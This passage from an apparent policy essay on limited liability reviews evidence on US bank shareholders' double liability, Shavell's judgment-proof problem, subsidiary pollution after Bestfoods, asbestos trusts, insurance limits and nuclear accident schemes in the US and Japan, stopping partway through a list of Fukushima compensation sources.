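Some shareholders tried to escape liability by transferring their shares before the bank failed. A director who knew that a bank was in trouble might "sell" shares to a friend with no money, on the understanding that the director still owned them. Courts allowed receivers to pursue the seller. They also generally held the person named in the bank's records liable, because depositors relied on those records to judge who backed the bank. Some states kept sellers liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay,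 even when the bank was sound at the time of the sale. Shareholders could not escape liability by putting shares in their children's names either. When a shareholder died, the receiver could claim against the estate, but had no priority over its other unsecured creditors.

Holding companies offered a more sophisticated way to avoid double liability. If Fay and her friends put their bank shares into a company that owned nothing else, the receiver would be demanding payment from a company with no money. The courts closed this gap by making the holding company's own shareholders liable, although they were usually reluctant to look behind a company. Without this exception, double liability would have been almost voluntary.

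The system required a great deal of litigation, including more than 50 US Supreme Court cases that upheld or clarified it. Nobody has established how much of the uncollected 48% was owed by shareholders who evaded payment and how much by shareholders who had gone broke. Many must have gone broke, because shareholders often lived in the town where the bank had made its bad loans.

### Closing before the money ran out

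Collection figures don't count any failures the rule prevented. Owners who would owe more money if their bank failed have a reason to close it when it is weak but can still pay its depositors and other creditors. The Comptroller granted 14,394 national bank charters up to 1937, and 5,907 of those banks closed voluntarily. Macey and Miller found that voluntary closures of national banks outnumbered forced ones by nearly three to one between 1913 and 1928.

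This evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because some banks that gave up a national charter presumably continued under a state one, and others may have sold their business for ordinary reasons. Finding out whether double liability prevented failures requires comparing banks that had it with banks that didn't.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with and without the rule, using data from 1892 to 1930. Banks in double-liability states took less risk and failed less often in normal times. In banking crises the pattern reversed, especially in 1930, when states with limited liability had fewer failures. Comparing whole states is difficult because they differed in many ways besides liability. A farming state with many tiny banks might adopt double liability because its banks were fragile, and would then have more failures than other states regardless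 of the rule's effect.

Mitchener and Richardson used national banks to account for differences in local economic conditions. National banks in Missouri and Illinois followed the same rules but faced different local economies, so the gap between them indicates how much of the difference between the state-chartered banks there came from local conditions. The researchers used this method on state-by-state totals from 1910 to 1955 to examine leverage, the dollars of assets a bank holds for each dollar its owners have put in or left in. At higher leverage, a smaller loss wipes out the owners' stake.

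Leverage averaged about seven in the 1920s and was about half a point lower in double-liability states after the adjustment. A bank with $50,000 of owners' money would therefore hold about $25,000 less in loans and other assets than the same bank under limited liability. Double-liability banks could also lose a larger share of their loans before becoming insolvent, about 20.8% instead of 19.2%. These differences are real but fairly small, and because the data are state totals, they can't show which banks were more cautious.

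### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

The best evidence on failure itself comes from Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*. They followed about 4,200 state-chartered banks from 1929 to February 1933, just before the government closed every bank in the country for a few days. They paired each of six states where bank shareholders had limited liability with one or more neighbours that had double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Missouri with Kentucky.

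Both sides of each pair had to lie in the same district of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because its regional branches treated struggling banks very differently. National banks had to have failed at similar rates on both sides of the border, which suggests that the Depression hit the two areas about equally hard. The study also compared only banks of similar size, because small banks failed far more often.

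About 29% of the double-liability banks got into serious trouble, compared with 37% of the limited-liability banks. Serious trouble meant closing permanently or temporarily, needing a takeover, or having to raise emergency capital. The overall gap was 8.4 percentage points, and double-liability banks had the lower rate in all eight pairs, though by varying amounts.

More than half of the gap comes from takeovers, which were usually a sign of failure in this period. Owners' capital shrank in 84% of the mergers with complete records. The gap was 9 points when only takeovers and permanent closures are counted.

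Aldunate and colleagues then tested the result in several ways. It held when they left out members of the Federal Reserve, and when they kept only banks too small to qualify for a national charter, which could not easily have chosen their liability rule. State regulators were no laxer, on average, where liability was limited. Controlling for all the regulatory differences at once cut the gap to 6.3 points, though 12 states are few for estimating the effects of five such controls. Adding national banks as a comparison group raised the gap to about 10 points but made the estimate less precise, with roughly a 1 in 10 probability of so large a gap arising by chance. I find the result convincing overall, mainly because the same thing happened in such different places.

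Under double liability, shareholders make their second payment only after the bank has closed, so the money can't keep the bank open as extra capital could. If double-liability banks failed less, somebody must have behaved differently beforehand. Aldunate and his colleagues found no difference in leverage or cash in 1928, so they think the limited-liability banks had made riskier loans or took bigger gambles after their first losses. This is an inference, because the records rarely list individual loans, but it fits the reasons banks gave for closing. Borrowers' failure to repay on time accounted for much more of the extra closures among limited-liability banks than depositors' withdrawals did.

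### The depositors' side

Double liability also protects depositors, who may then stop paying attention to the bank's risks. Suppose someone has $100 in a bank and hears a rumour that puts the chance of failure at 10%. Under limited liability she expects to get $60 back if the bank fails, so she loses $4 on average by staying. Under double liability she expects $70, so she loses $3 on average. If the interest is worth $3.50 to her, she withdraws under limited liability and stays under double liability. Bankers have a reason to avoid bad loans if they know depositors will leave at the first bad rumour. Double liability weakens that reason, but it also gives shareholders a stronger reason to avoid bad loans.

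Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, modeled this argument mathematically and showed that double liability could raise or lower risk overall. They tested it on 302 banks in New York and New Jersey, all members of the Federal Reserve and so subject to the same rules on capital and reserves. Shareholders had double liability in all of these banks except New Jersey's state-chartered ones.

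Between 1925 and mid-1929, the New Jersey state banks held no less cash or capital than the comparison would predict. During the Depression, their deposits fell by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months, nearly as much as the typical bank's loss of about 2.8% over the same time. They had also been paying depositors higher interest throughout, as if depositors wanted compensation for the missing guarantee. Easterbrook and Fischel would expect this of creditors who can set a price for risk.

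Anderson and colleagues conclude that double liability calmed depositors but may have failed to restrain banks. Their evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They measured risk by cash and capital, where Aldunate and his colleagues also found no difference, but a bank can have plenty of both and still hold many bad loans. The withdrawals could mean that depositors without a guarantee were more watchful, or that the New Jersey banks were in worse shape and depositors had noticed. Aldunate and his colleagues favour the second explanation because banks with limited liability failed more often in their data.

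### Whose liability mattered

Neither study shows whether double liability worked through ordinary shareholders or through the people who ran the banks. In small American banks these were often the same people. Federal law required every director of a national bank, including the president, to own at least $1,000 of its stock at par.

Koudijs and colleagues used wedding dates, as the study of Southern couples did, to isolate the effect of a bank president's personal liability. National banks in New England between 1867 and 1880 all had double liability, and their presidents held large stakes. But from the 1840s the New England states had passed laws that protected a wife's property only if the couple married afterwards.

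Suppose two bank presidents each own $10,000 of their bank's stock at par and $4,000 of other property, and each has a wife who brought $6,000 to the marriage. The bank fails and the receiver demands $10,000 from each president. The one who married before the law protected wives' property can lose the household's remaining $10,000. The one who married afterward can lose only his own $4,000, so his effective liability is 40% of the statutory amount.

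Banks run by presidents who had married after a protective law had higher leverage and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. That is hard to explain by age, although presidents who married later would generally have been younger, and younger bankers may be bolder.

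This is the clearest evidence that personal liability changes how a company behaves, because the banks had the same regulator and the same nominal rule. Shareholders in both sorts of bank had the same liability, so the evidence also supports William Mitchell's view, after the Glasgow failure, that the liability of the people in control is what counts.

Greater care could have done harm if it meant refusing good borrowers, but the same study found no sign that local firms invested less. That finding is based on about 1,000 firms in the 1870 census and their use of one expensive technology, steam power, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Firms used steam more in counties with more bank capital, whether or not the banks' presidents had protected households.

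### Did the rule reduce bank capital?

Double liability might have led banks to hold less capital for every dollar they lent, because depositors accepted instead the shareholders' promise to pay if the bank failed. Or it might have led investors to put less money into banks altogether.

Studies disagree on whether double liability led banks to hold more capital. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn 2015) found that leverage rose after banks became subject to the rule, and Macey and Miller also found that double-liability banks operated with thinner capital. Mitchener and Richardson found the opposite for 1910 to 1955, and the two Depression studies found no difference just before the crash. The disagreement isn't surprising, because shareholders who could lose more had a reason to hold more capital, while depositors who could recover more had less reason to insist on it,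 and the balance could easily shift from one period to another. Britain's limited banks, which had to hold more capital than unlimited ones, fit Bodenhorn's finding.

The second question matters more for Milei's claim that investors need limited liability. According to Mitchener and Richardson's summary, Benjamin Esty's 1998 study of four states between 1900 and 1919 found that fewer new banks opened where liability was stricter, so double liability did put some investors off.

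Double liability did not put off enough investors to cause a shortage of banks. In 1926 the United States had about 27,000 banks, and shareholders in all 7,972 national banks and in most states' own banks could have to pay a second time if their bank failed. Regulators later complained that rural areas had too many banks. But most banks were small and local, with owners who knew the business, so they are poor evidence of what thousands of distant, passive investors will accept. Such investors arrived in the 1920s and helped to end double liability.

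### Why it was repealed

During the stock market boom of the 1920s, many people bought shares in banks they had no connection with. Others had inherited their shares. When banks began failing in large numbers, receivers billed these shareholders for losses they had done nothing to cause, just when they were least able to pay. The hardship created a political movement against double liability. Depositors had little reason to defend it because so many shareholders could not pay.

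Officials also wanted investors to put new money into banks, and the risk of a second payment made bank shares hard to sell. In 1933 Congress removed double liability from newly issued national bank shares and created federal deposit insurance. In 1935 it allowed national banks to end the liability on their older shares from July 1937, if they gave six months' notice and built up their reserves of retained profit. Most states followed within a few years. By 1953 only 25 of almost 5,000 national banks had not given notice, and Congress ended the liability for those banks.

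Deposit insurance compensated depositors far better than double liability had, paying them quickly and in full up to the insured amount, whatever the shareholders owned. But it did nothing to make shareholders careful, and states differed in what they required of banks in exchange for ending double liability. Mitchener and Richardson found that leverage rose by about half a point where banks had to join the insurance scheme, and fell by about the same amount where they had to retain more profit. Where states required both, the two effects cancelled out.

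Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, think double liability lasted as long as it suited the banks and their creditors. It worked when a bank had a few well-known local owners, but less well as big banks gained many shareholders who could neither watch the managers nor be relied on to pay. They also suggest that large shareholders had quietly sold their shares in the big banks before depositors began to run. If so, the most effective way to escape double liability was to sell early, which was legal, to someone who understood the bank less well.

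Macey and Miller called the switch from double liability to deposit insurance a mistake. Evidence from the Depression supports their view that double liability was still preventing bank failures when Congress abandoned it. They are less persuasive on compensation, because depositors of failed national banks had been losing more than a third of their money.

### Harm to people who were not customers

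Nearly all of this evidence is about depositors, who chose their bank and could ask for more interest. The federal statute covered a bank's "contracts, debts, and engagements" and did not mention wrongful harm. Banks seldom injured bystanders. The closest thing to an involuntary creditor was someone hurt by a panic, such as a shopkeeper whose sound bank stopped lending because others nearby had failed. Such people had no claim on the failed banks' shareholders, but they benefited from double liability to the extent that it prevented failures.

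Bank losses were also usually small enough for double liability to cover a substantial part of them. The assets that examiners classed as worthless came to less than 82% of a failed bank's capital in half of failures, and less than three times its capital in nine out of ten. With losses of that size, a second payment equal to the first would help creditors considerably, and the prospect of making it was a serious threat to shareholders.

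Once a bank's losses are large enough, a shareholder's liability stops growing. Fay owes $1,000 whether her bank is $100,000 or $100 million short, so her liability gives her a reason to avoid any failure but no extra reason to avoid the worst ones.

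## Who pays when a company causes more harm than it can cover?

People who live beside a chemical plant, unlike a bank's depositors, have made no agreement with the company's owners. One accident there can cause damage costing many times what the company is worth.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis of how a company behaves when it can't cover the harm it might cause. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

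### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a company is worth $1 million, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its work does $100 million of damage to strangers. A precaution would cut that chance to 0.05%. Let *d* be the reduction in the yearly chance, *H* the harm, and *A* the most the company can lose. If *A* is smaller than *H*, then:

- The precaution is worth *d × H* to society, which is 0.0005 × $100 million, or $50,000 a year.
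- It is worth *d × A* to the company, which is 0.0005 × $1 million, or $500 a year.

If the precaution costs $10,000 a year, the company should buy it but won't. The company's incentive to take precautions is *A/H* of what it should be, which is 1% here. That fraction is the same for every precaution that makes this accident less likely.

In Shavell's own version, the company can choose any level of care. If it spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)H*, where *H* is the harm an accident causes. A company that cares only about money instead minimises *x + p(x)A*, where *A* is its assets. It stops spending once another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar of expected loss, which happens sooner when *A* is small. If *A* is small enough, it spends nothing.

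The same gap lets owners profit from work that does more harm than good, as in the earlier example of the company and its neighbours. Safety regulation can make companies take precautions they would otherwise skip, if regulators know what to demand. It does less to prevent harmful work, because a company can obey every safety rule and still do more harm to its neighbours than it earns.

The $500 figure applies under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then free the company from liability altogether, instead of halving its chance of having to pay. The precaution would be worth $1,000 a year to the company, twice as much as under strict liability but still only a fiftieth of its value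 to society.

Later theorists questioned whether poorer companies are always less careful. In a model by Beard, which Alberini and Austin summarise in work discussed below, victims cannot collect money that a bankrupt company has already spent on safety. A company that might fail therefore bears slightly less than the full cost of care, and may even spend too much on it. This effect matters when accidents are common, but in the example it raises the most the company would pay for the precaution only from $500 to about $500.25.

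Borrowing weakens the incentive further. Hansmann and Kraakman note that when a company goes bankrupt, lenders with security over its property are paid before accident victims. If the owners put in $200,000 and the company borrowed the other $800,000 from such lenders, the precaution would be worth only $100 a year to the owners.

Dividing the business up would also weaken the owners' incentive to take precautions. Suppose a $10 million company runs ten dangerous plants, each with the risk described above. An accident at any of them could cost the owners the full $10 million, so the precaution is worth $5,000 a year to them at each plant. If they put each plant in its own $1 million company, the precaution is worth only $500 a year at each plant, even though the plants are just as dangerous.

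### Small firms in hazardous industries

If companies behave this way, dangerous work should move into small firms when liability gets stricter. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this shift in the United States between 1967 and 1980. It focused on hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease decades later, where the damages are large and a company has time to reorganize before anyone sues. A later version of the study, Ringleb and Wiggins (2002), explains that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s gave firms a reason to spin off such work.

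Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to compare industries and found that small firms formed at a noticeably higher rate in hazardous industries than the general industrial trend would predict. Hansmann and Kraakman read this as strong evidence that firms were reorganising to escape damages claims. They say the study's main gap is that it did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger companies and how many were independent.

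Another difficulty is that federal regulation of workplace safety and pollution also expanded in the early 1970s, so some firms may have stayed small to avoid regulators' attention rather than lawsuits. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb (1992), in *Organizational Responses to Legal Liability*, found that firms whose workers were exposed to hazardous materials did less of their production in-house, and that small firms became more common in those industries. This supports the first study but is hardly independent of it, since Ringleb worked on both.

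A better check came from state laws on cleaning up toxic waste. These laws imposed strict liability on polluters in 27 states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of chemical spills across states and years. Where liability was strict, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. There was no such pattern for industrial solvents.

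A second study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), examined how serious the spills were. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which can make the law look useless or harmful. After adjusting for this, the study found that strict liability made spills less serious, though there were again signs that risky work was moving to small firms. Both studies used state totals because the spill records rarely identified the company, so the link to small firms is an inference.

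They also describe a case in which the company clearly could not pay. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought back the pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. By then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

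The oil industry is a counterexample. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its cargo off Alaska in 1989, Shell announced plans to use independent contractors to carry its crude oil, which Hansmann and Kraakman took as a sign of a coming trend. But *Liability and organizational choice* reports that oil companies as a whole contracted out less after liability rose. Its explanation is that a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can cost the oil company more than it saves by contracting out. This depends on victims still having some way to recover damages from the oil company, since otherwise the contractor's carelessness would cost it much less.

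### Pollution after Bestfoods

The best evidence on how owners respond comes from a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, on when a parent company must pay for pollution by a subsidiary, a company it owns. The case arose under Superfund, a federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which can easily bankrupt a subsidiary.

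Before 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, courts made it pay only if they could pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that, apart from veil piercing, a parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

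Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and the observations were split about evenly between the groups. Because one parent often had plants in both groups, they could compare plants with the same owner and plants that used the same chemical.

After the ruling, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the other group. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no change, as one would expect if the ruling caused the increase rather than something like a local economic boom. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1998.

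Akey and Appel also looked at why pollution rose, and found that the protected plants made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment. Their output and employment did not change measurably. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts, where a parent's liability mattered most. It included chemicals known to harm people.

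Investors seem to have valued the protection too. Share prices of the parent companies most affected rose by around 1% more than expected in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments. They did not move when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result from the judges' questions. Weinstein found no such gain in California, but creditors there rarely used the rule.

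One weakness of the result is that the plants reported their own emissions. Another is that about 85% of the records, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, show no waste going into the ground, so the percentages depend partly on how Akey and Appel handle zeros. Plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling increased that pollution by a similar proportion, which eases this concern. There are also only 11 court regions, which makes it hard to judge how much of a difference is due to chance, though the result held when Akey and Appel left out any one of them.

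In 2008 a court decision involving Apex Oil made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders then charged those companies more, and pollution fell among companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals concerned. So people with money at stake can make a company more careful even when they do not own it.

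These studies cover routine pollution, which happens often enough to be counted. Nobody can observe how careful companies are about an accident that happens once in a thousand years, and Shavell's formula suggests that their incentive to prevent one is much weaker.

### Who paid for asbestos

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and fireproofing, causes lung disease and cancer, often decades after someone breathes it in. Many victims worked with materials their employers had bought, so they had no contract with the manufacturer and no chance to bargain over the risk.

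Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It became the first company to use bankruptcy to set up a fund for people it had injured, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Under a section of the bankruptcy code, a company can hand its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets to a trust, which pays everyone who has a claim, including people who fall ill later. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2011 that asbestos had helped bankrupt about 100 companies, and that they had set up 60 trusts since 1988 with about $37 billion in total assets.

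By the end of 2010 the trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported from the same study. The average of about $5,300 a claim is a poor guide to what any one victim received in total, because many claims were for minor conditions and people who had worked with several companies' products could claim from several trusts.

An asbestos trust assigns each disease a value and then pays a percentage of it, so that some money remains for later victims. The Manville trust had money problems almost from its start in 1988 and was moving to percentage payments by 1994. In 2025 it paid 5.1%, according to the consumer site Drugwatch, while USG's trust paid 11% and DII Industries' paid 60%. The Celotex Asbestos Trust, created in a roofing manufacturer's bankruptcy, has paid 7% since June 2023, so someone whose claim it values at $100,000 gets $7,000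 before legal fees. The median across all trusts is 25%, according to the law firm Pintas' *The Role of Asbestos Trusts*.

Asbestos victims who fell ill later often got less, for no reason other than timing. *Dubious Distribution*, a report from the Institute for Legal Reform, found that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 had since cut their payments to an average of 60% of that year's level. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents defendants, but readers can easily check such cuts against what the trusts publish.

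Some of the loss fell on other companies. The consulting firm Bates White, which also works for defendants, argues that companies that stayed solvent have paid well above their historical share, while some victims collected twice, in court and again from the trusts. Victims' lawyers dispute such complaints. Neither side disputes that the trusts cannot pay in full, so some of the cost stayed with the victims or moved to businesses that had not gone bankrupt.

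The asbestos cases are better evidence about who pays for harm than about why companies caused it. When disease appears 30 years after exposure, the managers who made the decisions have retired and most of the shareholders have sold. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata rule, the people holding shares when the claims arrived would have paid, and the victims would have recovered more. But the rule would have made the earlier managers more careful only if investors at the time had understood the danger and paid less for the shares because of it.

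The law makes it even easier to avoid paying for harms that are slow to appear, because an owner can close the company first. Shareholders in a dissolved American company generally remain liable for only three to five years, and for no more than they received when it closed.

### Whether insurance fills the gap

Companies buy insurance, and one with $100 million of cover can pay for a $100 million accident. Easterbrook and Fischel expected managers to want insurance to protect their careers. Shavell explains why a company like the one in the example will usually buy too little.

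Suppose a company with $1 million in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. Full insurance at a fair price would cost $100,000 a year. Without insurance, the owners expect to lose only $1,000 a year, so 99% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Owners who dislike risk might pay somewhat more than $1,000 to protect their $1 million, but they are unlikely to pay 100 times as much. In Shavell's model, cautious owners buy no insurance if the company's assets are below a certain level, and owners who care only about the average outcome never buy any.

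If a company is fully insured, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions. An insurer that can check will cut the premium by $50,000 if the company takes the precaution, so the company will spend the $10,000. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to be careful than before because its own $1 million is now safe. Insurers can easily check whether a plant has fitted a safety valve, but not how well it trains its operators. The effect of compulsory insurance also depends on what insurers can check, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

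Some companies are rich enough to pay for very large harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the developers of the most advanced AI could pay if a court held them liable for about $20 billion, roughly what insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. But if one of them ran a dangerous service through a thinly funded subsidiary, only the subsidiary's money might be at risk, as in *Bestfoods*.

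### Reputation and managers' own liability

A company that hurts people may also lose customers. A study of airline crashes described in the magazine Regulation (1987) found that after the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.4% more than expected, or about $7.3 million a crash. But people under the flight path can't punish the airline by booking with another one, as passengers can.

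Reputation has a more basic limit when harms are very large. It is part of what the company is worth, so the $1 million already includes it. Once an accident has wiped out the company, the owners have no reputation left to lose. Reputation adds to what they could lose only if they have another business that would suffer. To protect its name, for example, American Express paid for the failure of its warehousing subsidiary.

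Managers could be personally liable as well, and the New England bank presidents were more careful when more of their household's property was at risk. But managers' wealth is limited too. If a manager with $2 million of savings had to pay after the accident, the precaution would be worth another $1,000 a year. To value the precaution at the full $50,000, the manager would have to fear the accident as much as losing $100 million.

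Prison might deter people whom the loss of their assets would not, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for them. These penalties are expensive to impose, though, and courts normally need proof of fault. The directors of the City of Glasgow Bank went to prison for falsifying balance sheets, which was easier to prove than bad lending would have been.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

Defenders of limited liability can accept all this and reply that risky ventures do a lot of good that their owners never get paid for. A new medicine or a cheaper way to deliver goods benefits many people besides the shareholders. *How to Count AIs* makes this argument for AI-run companies and adds that owners would not be fully protected, because existing legal doctrines already make them liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm.

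*Bestfoods* suggests that those doctrines can miss owners who could have prevented the harm. Under that ruling, a parent does not become liable for clean-up costs by appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget or setting its general policies. A parent that refused to fund a safety system would therefore usually not be liable. Other areas of law may be stricter with owners.

The argument about social gains is stronger, but limited liability is an odd way to reward them. In the example, it saves the owners an average of $99,000 a year, which is the yearly chance of the accident multiplied by the $99 million they would not pay. Because the saving grows with the danger of the work rather than its value, strangers give a large subsidy to a company that does dangerous work of no special value and nothing to one that invents something wonderful and harmless.

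The subsidy also discourages the precaution. Suppose the government instead gave the company $99,000 a year, and the owners had to pay the whole $100 million if the accident happened and were rich enough to do so. On average they would be as well off as under limited liability, so they would have the same reason to start the business. They would also buy the $10,000 precaution, because it would now save them an average of $50,000 a year.

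In Akey and Appel's study, the extra protection led to more pollution but no measurable increase in production or jobs. The study covered existing plants and did not measure how many new companies the ruling encouraged. People deciding whether to start a company may respond more strongly to such protection.

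## How have nuclear power, oil and shipping been made to cover large accidents?

When American utilities considered building nuclear reactors in the 1950s, limited liability already protected their shareholders but not the companies themselves. A bad accident could take everything a utility owned, including its coal plants and power lines. The industry wanted more protection, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what a utility would owe.

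### The American nuclear scheme

The cap came with a requirement to carry insurance, which now has two main layers and a small surcharge. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

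1. **Private insurance.** Each reactor site carries $500 million of cover. A single pool of insurers sells it, and a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for it in 2025.
2. **Charges on every reactor owner.** If the damage is higher, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. **A surcharge.** If that may not be enough, each owner can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

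Together these come to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay the victims more.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors owe $100 million per reactor. But they don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the last of the money arrives after more than four years.

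After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Victims need the scheme because every ordinary property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently in 2024, when it let the NRC cover newly licensed reactors until the end of 2065.

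The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, which was well within the first layer. Nobody has yet needed the second layer, which makes up more than nine-tenths of the total coverage. After an accident bad enough to need it, the public might well demand that the other reactors close. If they closed, their owners would owe the charges without the income to pay them.

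The scheme gives a utility only a weak financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If a utility's only reactor did $100 billion of damage to other people, the utility would owe $166 million, and the other reactor owners and the insurers would pay about $16 billion more. The utility would also lose a reactor worth billions of dollars, which is probably the stronger incentive, but that loss is the same whether the radiation reaches a village or a city.

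Sharing the second layer does give every owner a reason to worry about the others' reactors. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that outside observers have found it very effective. In one case it took unheeded warnings about a utility to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The threat of stricter regulation probably did more to produce this self-policing than a possible charge of $158 million, though no study separates the two effects.

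### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents. Supporters say it guarantees victims a source of money, possibly sooner than ordinary lawsuits would.

The critics are right in principle, but the size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a large accident, which nobody can measure. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The scheme would leave $83.7 billion of that unpaid, so the subsidy would average $837,000 a year, about three-quarters of what the owner pays for private insurance. It would be $84,000 a year if the chance were 1 in a million, and $8.4 million if it were 1 in 10,000.

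A plant with only small reactors, each producing less than 100 megawatts, pays nothing into the second layer and needs at most $74 million of insurance. Its liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays whatever part of that the insurance doesn't cover.

The Congressional Research Service judges that the cap was crucial to starting the industry, and the industry still calls it a prerequisite for new reactors. This is probably the closest historical parallel to Milei's "precondition". The cap was not sufficient, because American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s even though it stayed in place. It is harder to say whether the cap was necessary, but Japan built a large industry without one.

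### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) makes a reactor's operator liable for all nuclear damage, without proof of fault and with no upper limit. Nobody else can be liable to the victims. The operator is exempt only if an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" caused the damage. It must have ¥120 billion of cover for each site, and if the damage is greater, the state can help it pay.

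By 2011 Japan had 51 reactors, more than any country except the United States and France. Companies listed on the stock exchange ran almost all of them, with no legal cap on their liability. Private investment in nuclear power therefore did not require a cap, though the promise of state help may have reassured investors in much the same way.

Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, argues that the unlimited liability of Japan's nuclear operators was never real. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was worth ¥3.2 trillion on the stock market in January 2011, and a meltdown could do far more damage than that. TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, although waves of more than 28 metres had hit the Sanriku coast, to the north, in 1896 and 1933. In March 2011 a wave of 14 to 15 metres hit the plant, and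 three reactors melted down.

Ramseyer thinks limited liability made it profitable for TEPCO to build at Fukushima. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tohoku Electric operated under the same law and built its Onagawa plant on higher ground. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but its reactors shut down safely. Japanese regulators and courts had also accepted TEPCO's estimates of the earthquake risk. Ramseyer doubts that state ownership would have done better, because voters who want cheap electricity and live far from the reactors have much the same incentives as shareholders.

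### Who paid for Fukushima

The government decided that the tsunami did not excuse TEPCO from liability. Yukio Edano, its chief spokesman, told parliament that compensation would have no upper limit, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *No upper limit on TEPCO’s damages costs for nuclear accident* (2011). TEPCO could not pay that much, so parliament created a public body to supply the money. The *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011) cites the state's "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power as the reason.

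The public body gives TEPCO grants, which TEPCO passes on to victims. In August 2026 TEPCO told investors that it had already received ¥11.55 trillion in grants, plus ¥189 billion from its indemnity contract with the state (*Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*, 2026). It expects the final compensation bill to be ¥13.76 trillion, more than four times what the company was worth before the accident.

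Japan's Board of Audit examined how the state will get its money back. Its findings appear in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), a Japanese news report. The money comes from three main sources:

- All the nuclear operators pay a total of ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO's part is ¥67.5 billion, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident pay most of it.
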